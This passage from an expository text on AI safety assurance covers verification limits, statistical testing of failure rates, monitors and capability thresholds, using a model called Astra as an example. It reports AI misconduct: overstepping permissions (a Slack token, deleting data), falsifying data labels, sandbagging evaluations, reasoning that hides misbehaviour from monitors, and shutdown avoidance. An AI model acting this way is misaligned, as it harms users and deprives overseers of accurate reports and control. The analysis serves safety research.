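The mathematics doesn't determine which ε is enough. The US Census Bureau chose 19.61 for the 2020 data that states use to draw electoral districts, where too much noise would have made the counts less useful. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, gives advice on judging such guarantees but sets no universal ε. Differential privacy is an excellent threshold criterion once somebody has chosen the pass mark, but that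 choice needs the same sort of argument as HSE's limits on the risk of death.

### Certified robustness: how far an input can change

An attacker can often make an image classifier change its answer by altering the pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), gave a way to prove that no sufficiently small change will work. Randomised smoothing wraps an ordinary classifier in a vote:

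1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on a small batch of copies to find the likely winning label, then on a much larger batch, typically 100,000, to count its votes.
3. From the count, calculate a cautious lower limit p_A on the winner's true share of the vote and an upper limit p_B on the runner-up's.
4. Return the winning label, or no answer if the vote is too close.

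The answer then stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, which limits how much the vote can differ between the two images.

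If σ = 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, and p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of size 0.64 evenly across them, each value moves by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file. The attacker could instead change a single value by 0.64.

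Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images they used from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Because the method estimates votes by sampling, each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A certificate shows only that an answer is stable, so a classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit can have a certified radius for that wrong answer. A sticker on the sign or a different camera angle will usually change the image by more than any radius the method can certify.

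Other tools analyse the network itself instead of sampling its answers. Exact solvers can determine whether a small network ever breaks a stated rule, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster tools calculate bounds on each layer's output. One of the strongest, α,β-CROWN, can check image networks with millions of parameters when the rule covers only small changes to one image. This is far short of proving how a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters will respond to every possible request.

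### The verification trilemma

Better computers and tools may narrow this gap, but Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that they can't close it. She claims that no procedure for verifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, and a complete one never rejects an aligned system. A tractable one runs in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

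The argument starts by assuming that somebody has defined alignment mathematically, as a score with a pass mark. This makes the verifier's task easier than it is in practice, since nobody has written down a definition that settles whether Astra should have used that Slack token.

Agarwal then assumes that the procedure must work for a very broad class of networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple rules for common networks is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no tractable method can solve every problem of this kind. If they are right, no sound and complete procedure can be tractable. Agarwal also shows that the problem is undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation, but she accepts that deployed language models aren't in that class because their memory and precision are limited.

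Her other main premise is that alignment covers an unlimited range of inputs, so for any finite set of tests there are two systems, one aligned and one not, that give identical answers. In her example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a cutoff. The system counts as aligned if the cutoff is at most 0.05. Systems with cutoffs of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only for numbers between those values, so a verifier that tests no number in that range must pass both systems or fail both. A tractable verifier has time for only a limited number of tests, so there are always gaps between the numbers it tests.

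This last argument works only if the verifier can only ask the system questions. Anyone who opens the system and reads the cutoff knows the answer immediately, and developers have their models' weights. The argument therefore applies much more to outside testers than to developers.

The trilemma still holds, because the NP-completeness result rules out having all three virtues. But that result concerns the worst case across all networks, and a developer needs to certify only one. The developer can look for a design that is easy to verify, so completeness is the natural virtue to give up. If a sound verifier rejects a safe system, the developer loses time and tries another design. Programmers already accept this from compilers, which reject some programs that would have run well.

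Agarwal recovers a guarantee by applying the rule only to a bounded set of inputs. A procedure can then be sound and tractable, and its certificate covers every input in the set and none outside it. She tried this on a network with two inputs and 32 internal units. A fast method certified the rule on up to 49% of the intended region but was inconclusive at 64%.

This experiment is weak evidence for the trilemma, though, because the method was crude. A network of that size divides the plane of possible inputs into at most 529 flat pieces, so a computer could check each one exactly.

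Restricting the domain suits an aircraft controller because engineers can state the range of speeds and altitudes it will meet. It helps much less with a chatbot. VaultGemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵⁴⁰⁸ possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. Even a proof that covered all of them would not cover longer prompts.

### Gates for systems that modify themselves

A certificate for one version of a system may not apply to the next. This matters most when a system keeps changing its own parameters and a gate accepts or rejects each proposed change. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can allow endless improvement while keeping total risk bounded.

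Let δₙ (unrelated to the δ of differential privacy) be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and let TPRₙ be the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires the sum of all the δₙ to be finite and the sum of all the TPRₙ to be infinite. The first condition resembles a safety property, since it is meant to give the gate a real chance of never accepting an unsafe change. The second resembles a liveness property, since it is meant to ensure that the gate never stops accepting safe changes.

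A gate that keeps letting through 1% of unsafe changes fails the risk condition, because 10,000 unsafe proposals would lead to about 100 mistakes, and the number would keep growing. The gate has to become stricter over time. For example, if δₙ is 1/n², the total never exceeds 1.65.

The trouble is that a stricter gate also rejects more safe changes. Many gates are classifiers, which judge a change by features that safe and unsafe changes partly share. For these, Scrivens proves that

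TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is below 1. If the gate's risk falls like 1/n², or like any other power of n that gives a finite total, the expected number of safe changes it accepts is finite too. The system eventually stops improving. Some slower schedules escape this proof, but Scrivens also calculates a limit for any fixed number of steps.

Suppose there are a million steps and the δₙ may add up to 1, which allows a one-in-a-million chance of error per step. If the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, the threshold must be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change. That is 3.75 above the average safe change, so about 87 in a million safe changes would pass. A sound verifier that recognised half of the safe changes would accept 500,000.

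These numbers depend heavily on how much the curves overlap. With curves four standard deviations apart, the classifier can accept about 226,000 by the same calculation. Scrivens reports separations of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in three physical control systems. These results support the pessimistic case for those systems, but they don't establish how well a classifier could separate safe from unsafe changes to a language model.

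Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. Suppose a robot arm stays at least 10 cm from every obstacle, and engineers have proved that each unit of change in its parameters moves its path by at most 2 cm. A change smaller than five units cannot make the arm hit an obstacle, so a gate that accepts only such changes never accepts an unsafe one.

But the gate measures every change from the same starting point, so it can accept changes forever while the system stays within five units of that point. To move the system further, somebody has to verify a new starting point. The condition that TPRₙ have an infinite sum concerns only the number of accepted changes, so it can't guarantee endless improvement.

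Scrivens tested this sort of gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. "Safe" meant only that perplexity stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 sampled changes inside the permitted distance were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 sampled outside it. The claim of zero mistakes also depended on an estimate of how quickly perplexity could change, which Scrivens obtained by sampling and multiplied by five for caution. The experiment shows that the calculation can be done for a language model, but it doesn't prove that any model is safe in a sense most people would care about.

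### A proof covers the model of the world

The most ambitious use of proof, which supporters call guaranteed safe AI, would cover what AI systems do in the world. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, adopted this approach for a £59 million programme. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. People and AI systems would together build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and define harm. An AI would then search for a proof that the chance of harm stayed below a set figure, and a simple trusted program would check the proof.

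Critics object that such a proof covers only a model of the world. For example, a proof might show that a controller keeps a power grid stable whenever demand is below 40 gigawatts. If a storm brings down two lines that the model treats as permanent, the grid can lose power even though the proof is valid. The problem is worse for the threats people fear most. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require modeling its effects on the human body, which biologists can't do.

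Dalrymple accepted that teams of people would have to audit the world models. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 revision of the programme's plan, Ammann adds that monitors could compare incoming observations with the model and raise an alarm when the two don't match. This would help with the fallen power lines if the alarm came early enough and a safe fallback existed. It would help less with harms that nobody thought to measure.

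It is better to prove narrower properties. For example, a laboratory could try to prove that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. This doesn't require simulating a human body, but it provides no protection against pathogens that aren't on the list. Someone would also need to check that the actual machine matches the one described in the proof.

Narrow proofs have a good record in software. Ammann cites seL4, the small core of an operating system, which held up when professional attackers tested it on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But such proofs have taken a lot of work. Klein and colleagues' *seL4* (2009) reports about 20 person-years of work for roughly 8,700 lines of code, and the proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

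AI could greatly reduce the work of proving such properties, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct even if no one trusts the system that wrote it. People still have to get the requirement right, or a program may be verified without doing what they wanted. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

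ARIA's programme has moved in this direction. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped the planned machine-learning work because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency also dropped a planned funding call for applications such as energy grids and supply chains, and made cybersecurity the priority. According to Ammann, international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

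In late September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page still listed open funding for cybersecurity work. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a formally verified firewall. It has a much clearer pass mark than a gatekeeper for all powerful AI, because it must never let through a connection that its rules forbid. The rules could still be wrong, or an attacker could find a route the proof did not cover. The 2026 funding call sensibly included a separate track for teams to attack verified systems.

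## Failure rates that can be shown by testing

Testers can give a large language model thousands of tasks and count how often it deletes the wrong file. If the test is large enough and resembles real use, it can support the claim that such failures are rarer than some limit. This is weaker than proving that the model will never delete the wrong file, which nobody can do.

### The rule of three

A model that completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure may still have a true failure rate above zero. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks would complete all 3,000 without a failure about three times in four, while one that fails once in 100 would almost never do so. By convention, statisticians usually rule out failure rates that would give a clean result less than a 5% chance.

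If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the rule of three gives 3/n as the 95% confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at that confidence level. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1%, which is also the limit for the top grade in AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots.

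A model that handles a million tasks a day could have a failure rate under 0.1% and still fail nearly 1,000 times a day. A test that shows only that the rate is under 0.1% can't rule out that many failures, though the actual number may be lower. To support a claim of at most one failure a day, testers would need three million trials without a failure. For at most one failure a year, they would need more than a billion.

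The 95% is the test's chance of catching a model whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1%. Such a model still has a 5% chance of passing, and a developer who can try repeatedly has a much better chance. If a company retrains the model 20 times without improving it, and tests each version on 3,000 new tasks, there is a 64% chance that at least one version has no failures. A pass mark of this kind therefore needs a limit on retries, or at least a requirement to report them.

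### When the test finds failures

If a model fails once during testing, testers can still support the claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, but they need more trials. They now look for the failure rate at which one failure or none would occur only 5% of the time, so the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7. The table shows how many trials are needed to support a claim of "under 0.1%" for different numbers of failures, and how often a model would pass if its true failure rate were 0.05%, half the limit.

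| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a model with a 0.05% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

A test that allows no failures needs fewer trials than one that allows some, but it rejects a model with half the maximum allowed failure rate almost four times out of five. Whoever sets the pass mark has to require more trials or accept that many good models will fail.

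Testers also need to fix the number of trials in advance. Otherwise, a developer whose model fails on task 2,500 can keep adding tasks until the results meet the threshold, which is another way of retrying.

### One failure in a billion

Testing works well for limits like one in 1,000, but it is impractical for the limits that engineers set where a failure could kill hundreds of people. Aviation regulators, for example, expect an airliner's most critical functions to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on 1,000 machines.

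Two papers from 1993 made this argument about software. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* showed that a program's failure-free record is weak evidence about much longer periods. Someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who believes, after a feasible test, that a program fails only once per billion hours must be relying mostly on other reasons they had before the test.

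*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that the popular approach of having separate teams write several versions of a program does not solve the problem. Engineers had hoped that one version would work when another failed. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. But separate teams may make the same mistakes, and showing that their programs fail independently takes about as much testing as showing such a low failure rate directly.

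Failure rates are harder to establish for AI systems because engineers have less other evidence to add to the test results. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that engineers traditionally try to understand a critical system almost completely, so that testing only supports an argument from its design. They consider this infeasible for machine learning because training produces inner workings that are largely opaque. They prefer to put little trust in the AI component and surround it with simpler guards, ideally ones that engineers can verify by conventional means.

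This is good advice, but a guard doesn't remove the need for testing unless engineers can establish its reliability some other way. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks and a guard misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in a million tasks. But if the model tends to attempt the actions that the guard is worst at catching, the guard might miss one in ten, and a dangerous action would get through once in 10,000 tasks. Testers could measure the guard's miss rate on 3,000 dangerous actions that the model attempted, but collecting those would take about three million tasks, the same as the number of clean trials needed to test the model and guard together.

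### Driverless miles

Cars are an easier case than airliners because human drivers crash often enough to provide a benchmark. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

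That was the best case. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Measuring the death rate takes longer for safer cars because there are fewer deaths to count. A lower confidence level reduces the miles needed. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million death-free miles would be enough.

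Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by itself when Kalra and Paddock did this calculation. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best case, but it has not settled the question of deaths. In March, at 220.6 million miles, Waymo was not yet reporting fatal crashes as a separate category because it had too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

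For more common crashes, the evidence is strong. According to Waymo, its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. These figures imply that its cars had about three such crashes and that human drivers would have had 58. A count of three is compatible with a true rate about two and a half times as high, which would still be roughly 87% below the human rate.

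The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, also found a reduction when it analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), though their rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. Police-reportable crashes include some without injuries, so this reduction isn't directly comparable with the company's.

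The benchmark is also debatable. Waymo adjusts it for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, and the comparison leaves out freeways and appreciable snow. The human average includes drunk drivers, and Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes. Using only sober, attentive drivers would set a stricter pass mark, but their crash rate is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles they drive.

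These miles also come from many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo pools them because each version alone has too few miles for a useful comparison. A good record for the whole fleet is some evidence about next month's software, but a new version could have a new fault. Waymo therefore judges each release by separate criteria before putting it on the road, and it says the crash statistics aren't meant to establish what level of safety is enough.

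Waymo collected this evidence by operating a taxi service on public roads. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that companies couldn't show by test-driving alone, before release, that their cars would cause few enough deaths and injuries. Ten years later that still looks right. The evidence shows that releasing the cars turned out well for injuries, but regulators had to decide whether to allow the release before they had that evidence.

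### Graders that make mistakes

Serious crashes are fairly easy to count because they usually lead to a police report or a deployed airbag. In a test of a language model, a grader has to decide whether each output is a failure. In large tests the grader is often another language model, which makes mistakes.

Suppose a model handles 100,000 tasks and fails on 100 of them, a true failure rate of 0.1%. The grader flags 90 of these failures. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 good outputs, or 999 of them. The measured failure rate is therefore about 1.1%, and fewer than one in ten flags is a real failure. A perfect model would get about 1,000 flags, so the result barely distinguishes a perfect model from one that fails 100 times.

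Testers can correct for this if they know how good the grader is. If *q* is the share of outputs flagged, *f* the false-alarm rate and *s* the share of real failures caught, the true rate is

(q − f)/(s − f).

In the example, this gives the correct failure rate, (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.1%. But the answer is extremely sensitive to *f*. If testers believe the false-alarm rate is 0.9%, they will calculate a failure rate of 0.21%. If they believe it is 1.1%, they will get a rate slightly below zero. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points, they would have to run the grader on about 150,000 outputs they already know to be good.

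It is usually easier to have people check the flagged outputs. In the example, they would read 1,089 outputs instead of 100,000 and could discard nearly all the false alarms.

Missed failures are harder to find because they are scattered among the 98,911 outputs without a flag. If a person reads 3,000 of these and finds no failures, the rule of three shows only that fewer than 0.1% of them are failures. That would still allow about 99 missed failures, roughly as many as the model made in total. Misses also weaken the conclusion from a test with no flags. If the grader catches only half of all failures, 3,000 trials without a flag show only that the failure rate is below 0.2%, not 0.1%.

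### Astra's 54,000 coding tasks

OpenAI's simulation of coding work, the source of the Slack token case, shows how much a large test can establish. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks on which its staff had used Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had both Astra and its predecessor, Sol, write a new one, while a language model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

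Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the two models were equally prone to this behaviour, each of the 107 flags would be as likely to fall on one as on the other, and Astra would receive 53.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.2. Astra's 34 is almost four standard deviations below that average, which would happen by chance only about once in several thousand tests. The improvement is therefore clear, but the reduction in flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 69%.

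With 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on Astra's rate is about 0.083%. If the flags are accurate, Astra would pass a limit of 0.1% and clearly fail a limit of 0.01%. OpenAI calls the prevalence of the flagged behaviour "very low" but states no limit for it, so the result doesn't show whether Astra's rate is low enough.

Astra received a serious flag about once in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a company with 1,000 engineers who each gave it 20 tasks a day could expect about 12 serious flags a day. That may be tolerable if most are like the Slack case and somebody notices them quickly, but not if several involve deleted customer data. Running ten times as many tasks would give a more precise rate, but the company would still have to decide how much of this behaviour it could accept.

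The monitor adds a second uncertainty. OpenAI reports that all severity 4 flags so far have been false alarms or come from artificial tests of the monitor, so the monitor sometimes overstates what a model has done. It can also miss misbehaviour. If it caught only half of Astra's serious misbehaviour, the true rate would be about 0.125%, and Astra would exceed the 0.1% limit.

The monitor's misses matter less for the comparison if it misses the same share of misbehaviour for both models. It may not, because it relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour than Sol's. A detection gap would explain the whole improvement only if the monitor were less than half as good at catching Astra's serious misbehaviour as Sol's. For instance, if it caught 80% of Sol's, it would have to catch only 37% of Astra's. That seems unlikely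 for actions as visible as deleting data, but a smaller gap could easily explain part of the improvement.

### Independence and likeness to real use

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose testers write 100 prompts and rephrase each one in 30 ways, for 3,000 trials. If a model that handles one version of a prompt nearly always handles the others, those trials provide little more information than 100 independent ones. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 3%, not 0.1%.

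Tests also have to resemble real use, because a small change in the prompt can greatly change the failure rate. In Apollo Research's test for falsified data labels, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt also explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. For the runs with the explanation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015%. The failure rate without it was 0.17%, about eleven times as high. The bound is valid only for prompts that include the explanation, which most users wouldn't think to add.

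OpenAI tried to make its coding simulation realistic, and tested it by showing a judge model the original version of a task and Astra's simulated one and asking which was real. The judge picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This is quite good, but the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, who may ask for different things from outside customers, so OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use.

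The simulation also covered only the last turn of each conversation, so it would miss problems that build up over several turns. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test more often than Sol's did (9.6% of tasks against 2.8%), which could make its behaviour look better than it would be in real work. On tasks where neither model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so voiced suspicion, at least, doesn't explain the difference.

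### Forecasting failures that the test didn't find

A test of 1,000 queries gives little direct evidence about a failure that occurs once in 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate the risk of such rare failures from the same queries. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that the model refuses once might get a harmful answer on the five-hundredth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate it directly for one specific answer. By this measure, queries that have never produced a harmful answer can still differ in risk.

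The forecast relies on a pattern among the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. As an invented example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 1 in 10⁴, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10². The exponent has halved from 4 to 2. If it keeps halving, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of 1 in 10, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 3. In practice, the method converts the probability *p* of each of the ten riskiest queries in the test to the score −log(−log p), fits a line to those scores, and extends it to larger *n*.

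Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 queries, made forecasts from a small sample, and compared them with results from larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% were.

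The forecasts were still off by an average factor of about 50 across all settings, although the largest ratios must mostly have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

The choice of curve greatly affects the forecast. Jones and colleagues also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, not just the riskiest ones. In forecasting how often queries would exceed a given level of risk, their own method was off by a factor of about six or seven on average, while the bell curve was off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. The bell curve underestimated the scores of the riskiest queries only moderately, but that was enough to make it vastly underestimate how often such queries would occur.

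Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful answer or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but is only a stand-in for useful instructions. In a smaller and more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

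The method also worked fairly well for a different kind of failure. It forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down in multiple-choice questions, when given many different system prompts (the standing instructions that a business writes for its chatbot). A model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do with real tools, so this result is better evidence about the forecasting method than about the danger.

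A forecast fails when real queries differ in kind from the test queries. This happens most obviously when attackers adjust their prompts to the model's answers, but ordinary customers may also find new uses for a model. Because the line is fitted to only ten queries, an unlucky sample can change the forecast a lot. A small sample may also lack the kind of query that accounts for most of the risk at larger scale.

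The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would have required generating them. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, which is plausible but untested. They also give no margins of error for individual forecasts, so a developer can't yet get a confidence bound from the line.

A tenfold forecasting error matters less for stopping a release than for approving one. If a company expects a billion queries and forecasts that one in 100,000 will reliably produce weapon instructions, it should expect 10,000 such queries, and still 1,000 if the forecast is ten times too high. A forecast of one in five billion looks like a pass because the expected number is only 0.2, but if that forecast is ten times too low, the company should expect two.

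## Capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

The leading companies base their safety rules mainly on capability thresholds, and much less on risk thresholds, because the chance of a catastrophe is hard to estimate.

A capability threshold marks the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. A model passes if it stays below that point. The pass covers only the danger that the threshold measures, so a model that passes may still lie to its users or delete their files.

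OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels that require safeguards. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and it must have safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and it must also have safeguards during development. At both levels the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A group of internal safety leaders reviews whether they do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. So although the framework defines the levels that trigger safeguards, people must judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

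### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

A single success can show that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a fully updated browser unaided. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because it may have failed the test for other reasons. The testers may have written poor prompts, allowed too little time or left out a useful tool, or the model may have done badly on purpose.

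Anthropic has run into the first kind of problem. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, posted on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models.

Developers usually rule out an ability with an easier test. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making one. Passing the test proves much less, since many harmless models can answer those questions too.

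Suppose testers start with a 20% probability that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass an easy capability test 99% of the time, and a harmless one 30% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous drops to about 0.4%, which most people would accept as ruling the danger out. If it passes, the probability rises to 45%, which is inconclusive. The test also becomes less informative as models improve. Once 95% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability only from 20% to 21%.

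A developer can classify a model as above the threshold, below it, or in a third category, where the developer "cannot rule out" that it is above. The third category reflects uncertain evidence, which better tests may resolve either way, but the developer has to decide which safeguards to use in the meantime. Stronger safeguards may waste money if the model is not dangerous, but treating it as harmless may leave a dangerous model without them.

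### Which dangers get a threshold

Under OpenAI's published criteria, an ability deserves a threshold if its risk is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Roughly, this means that the ability could believably lead to serious harm and that evaluations can track the ability as it grows. "Net new" excludes harms that people could cause just as well without the AI. The last criterion covers harms that happen at once or that nobody can undo. A limit set in advance is less necessary for harms that build slowly and can be repaired, because a company can watch for them and respond.

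In April 2025 three kinds of ability met these criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI listed five more as research categories, which could also lead to severe harm but didn't yet meet the criteria. These were acting autonomously over long periods, deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), self-replicating and adapting, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological abilities. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and handles it through rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

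Measurability differs from the other four criteria because it depends on what testers know how to do. A danger can be plausible, severe, new and permanent and still get no threshold because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which criterion each research category fails, but sandbagging very likely fails measurability, since testers would have to detect an ability the model is hiding.

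Sandbagging also complicates testing in the tracked categories, because a model that deliberately fails a cybersecurity test looks the same as a model below the threshold. Until testers can measure sandbagging, they have to assume that the model was trying whenever they conclude that it is below a threshold.

OpenAI's requirements at a given level also depend partly on what its competitors do. It reserves the right to change them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

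### Astra between 7 August and 1 September

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Expert assessments also supported this conclusion. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

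A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected systems. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish. Nobody had yet shown that Astra could do either.

Even so, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security controls, and it set up monitors to read Astra's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. In this case, a finding of "cannot rule out" triggered much the same precautions as a positive finding would have.

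By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, but the strength of its evidence varied widely. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. This score is weak evidence because the threshold concerns unknown flaws, and Astra might have seen the published ones in training.

OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed only between June and August. The flaws were in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than Sol did, and wrote far less text in the process. During the test, it also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

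The experts' tests came closest to the definition. Against a hardened browser, Astra built an attack that took control of the computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. It also combined several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results cover one browser, one operating system and one JavaScript engine, whereas the definition refers to "many" systems and flaws of "all severity levels". OpenAI had to infer that Astra could do the same elsewhere. The inference seems reasonable, since attackers have spent years on browsers and operating systems, and the makers have fixed the easier flaws. It was also fairly safe, because a mistake would mainly have led to unnecessary safeguards. If Astra had failed to break into the same three targets, that would have been far too little evidence to rule the ability out.

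OpenAI ran the V8 test on the version of Astra it offers to vetted defenders, which has looser restrictions. This was the right version to test because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do once somebody gets past its refusals.

In the same announcement, OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Much of the published evidence was comparative. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol. OpenAI relies on other layers to catch what the model doesn't refuse, but it published no minimum acceptable refusal rate. The rule did make OpenAI delay its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when it had put new security requirements in place.

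### If-then commitments at Anthropic

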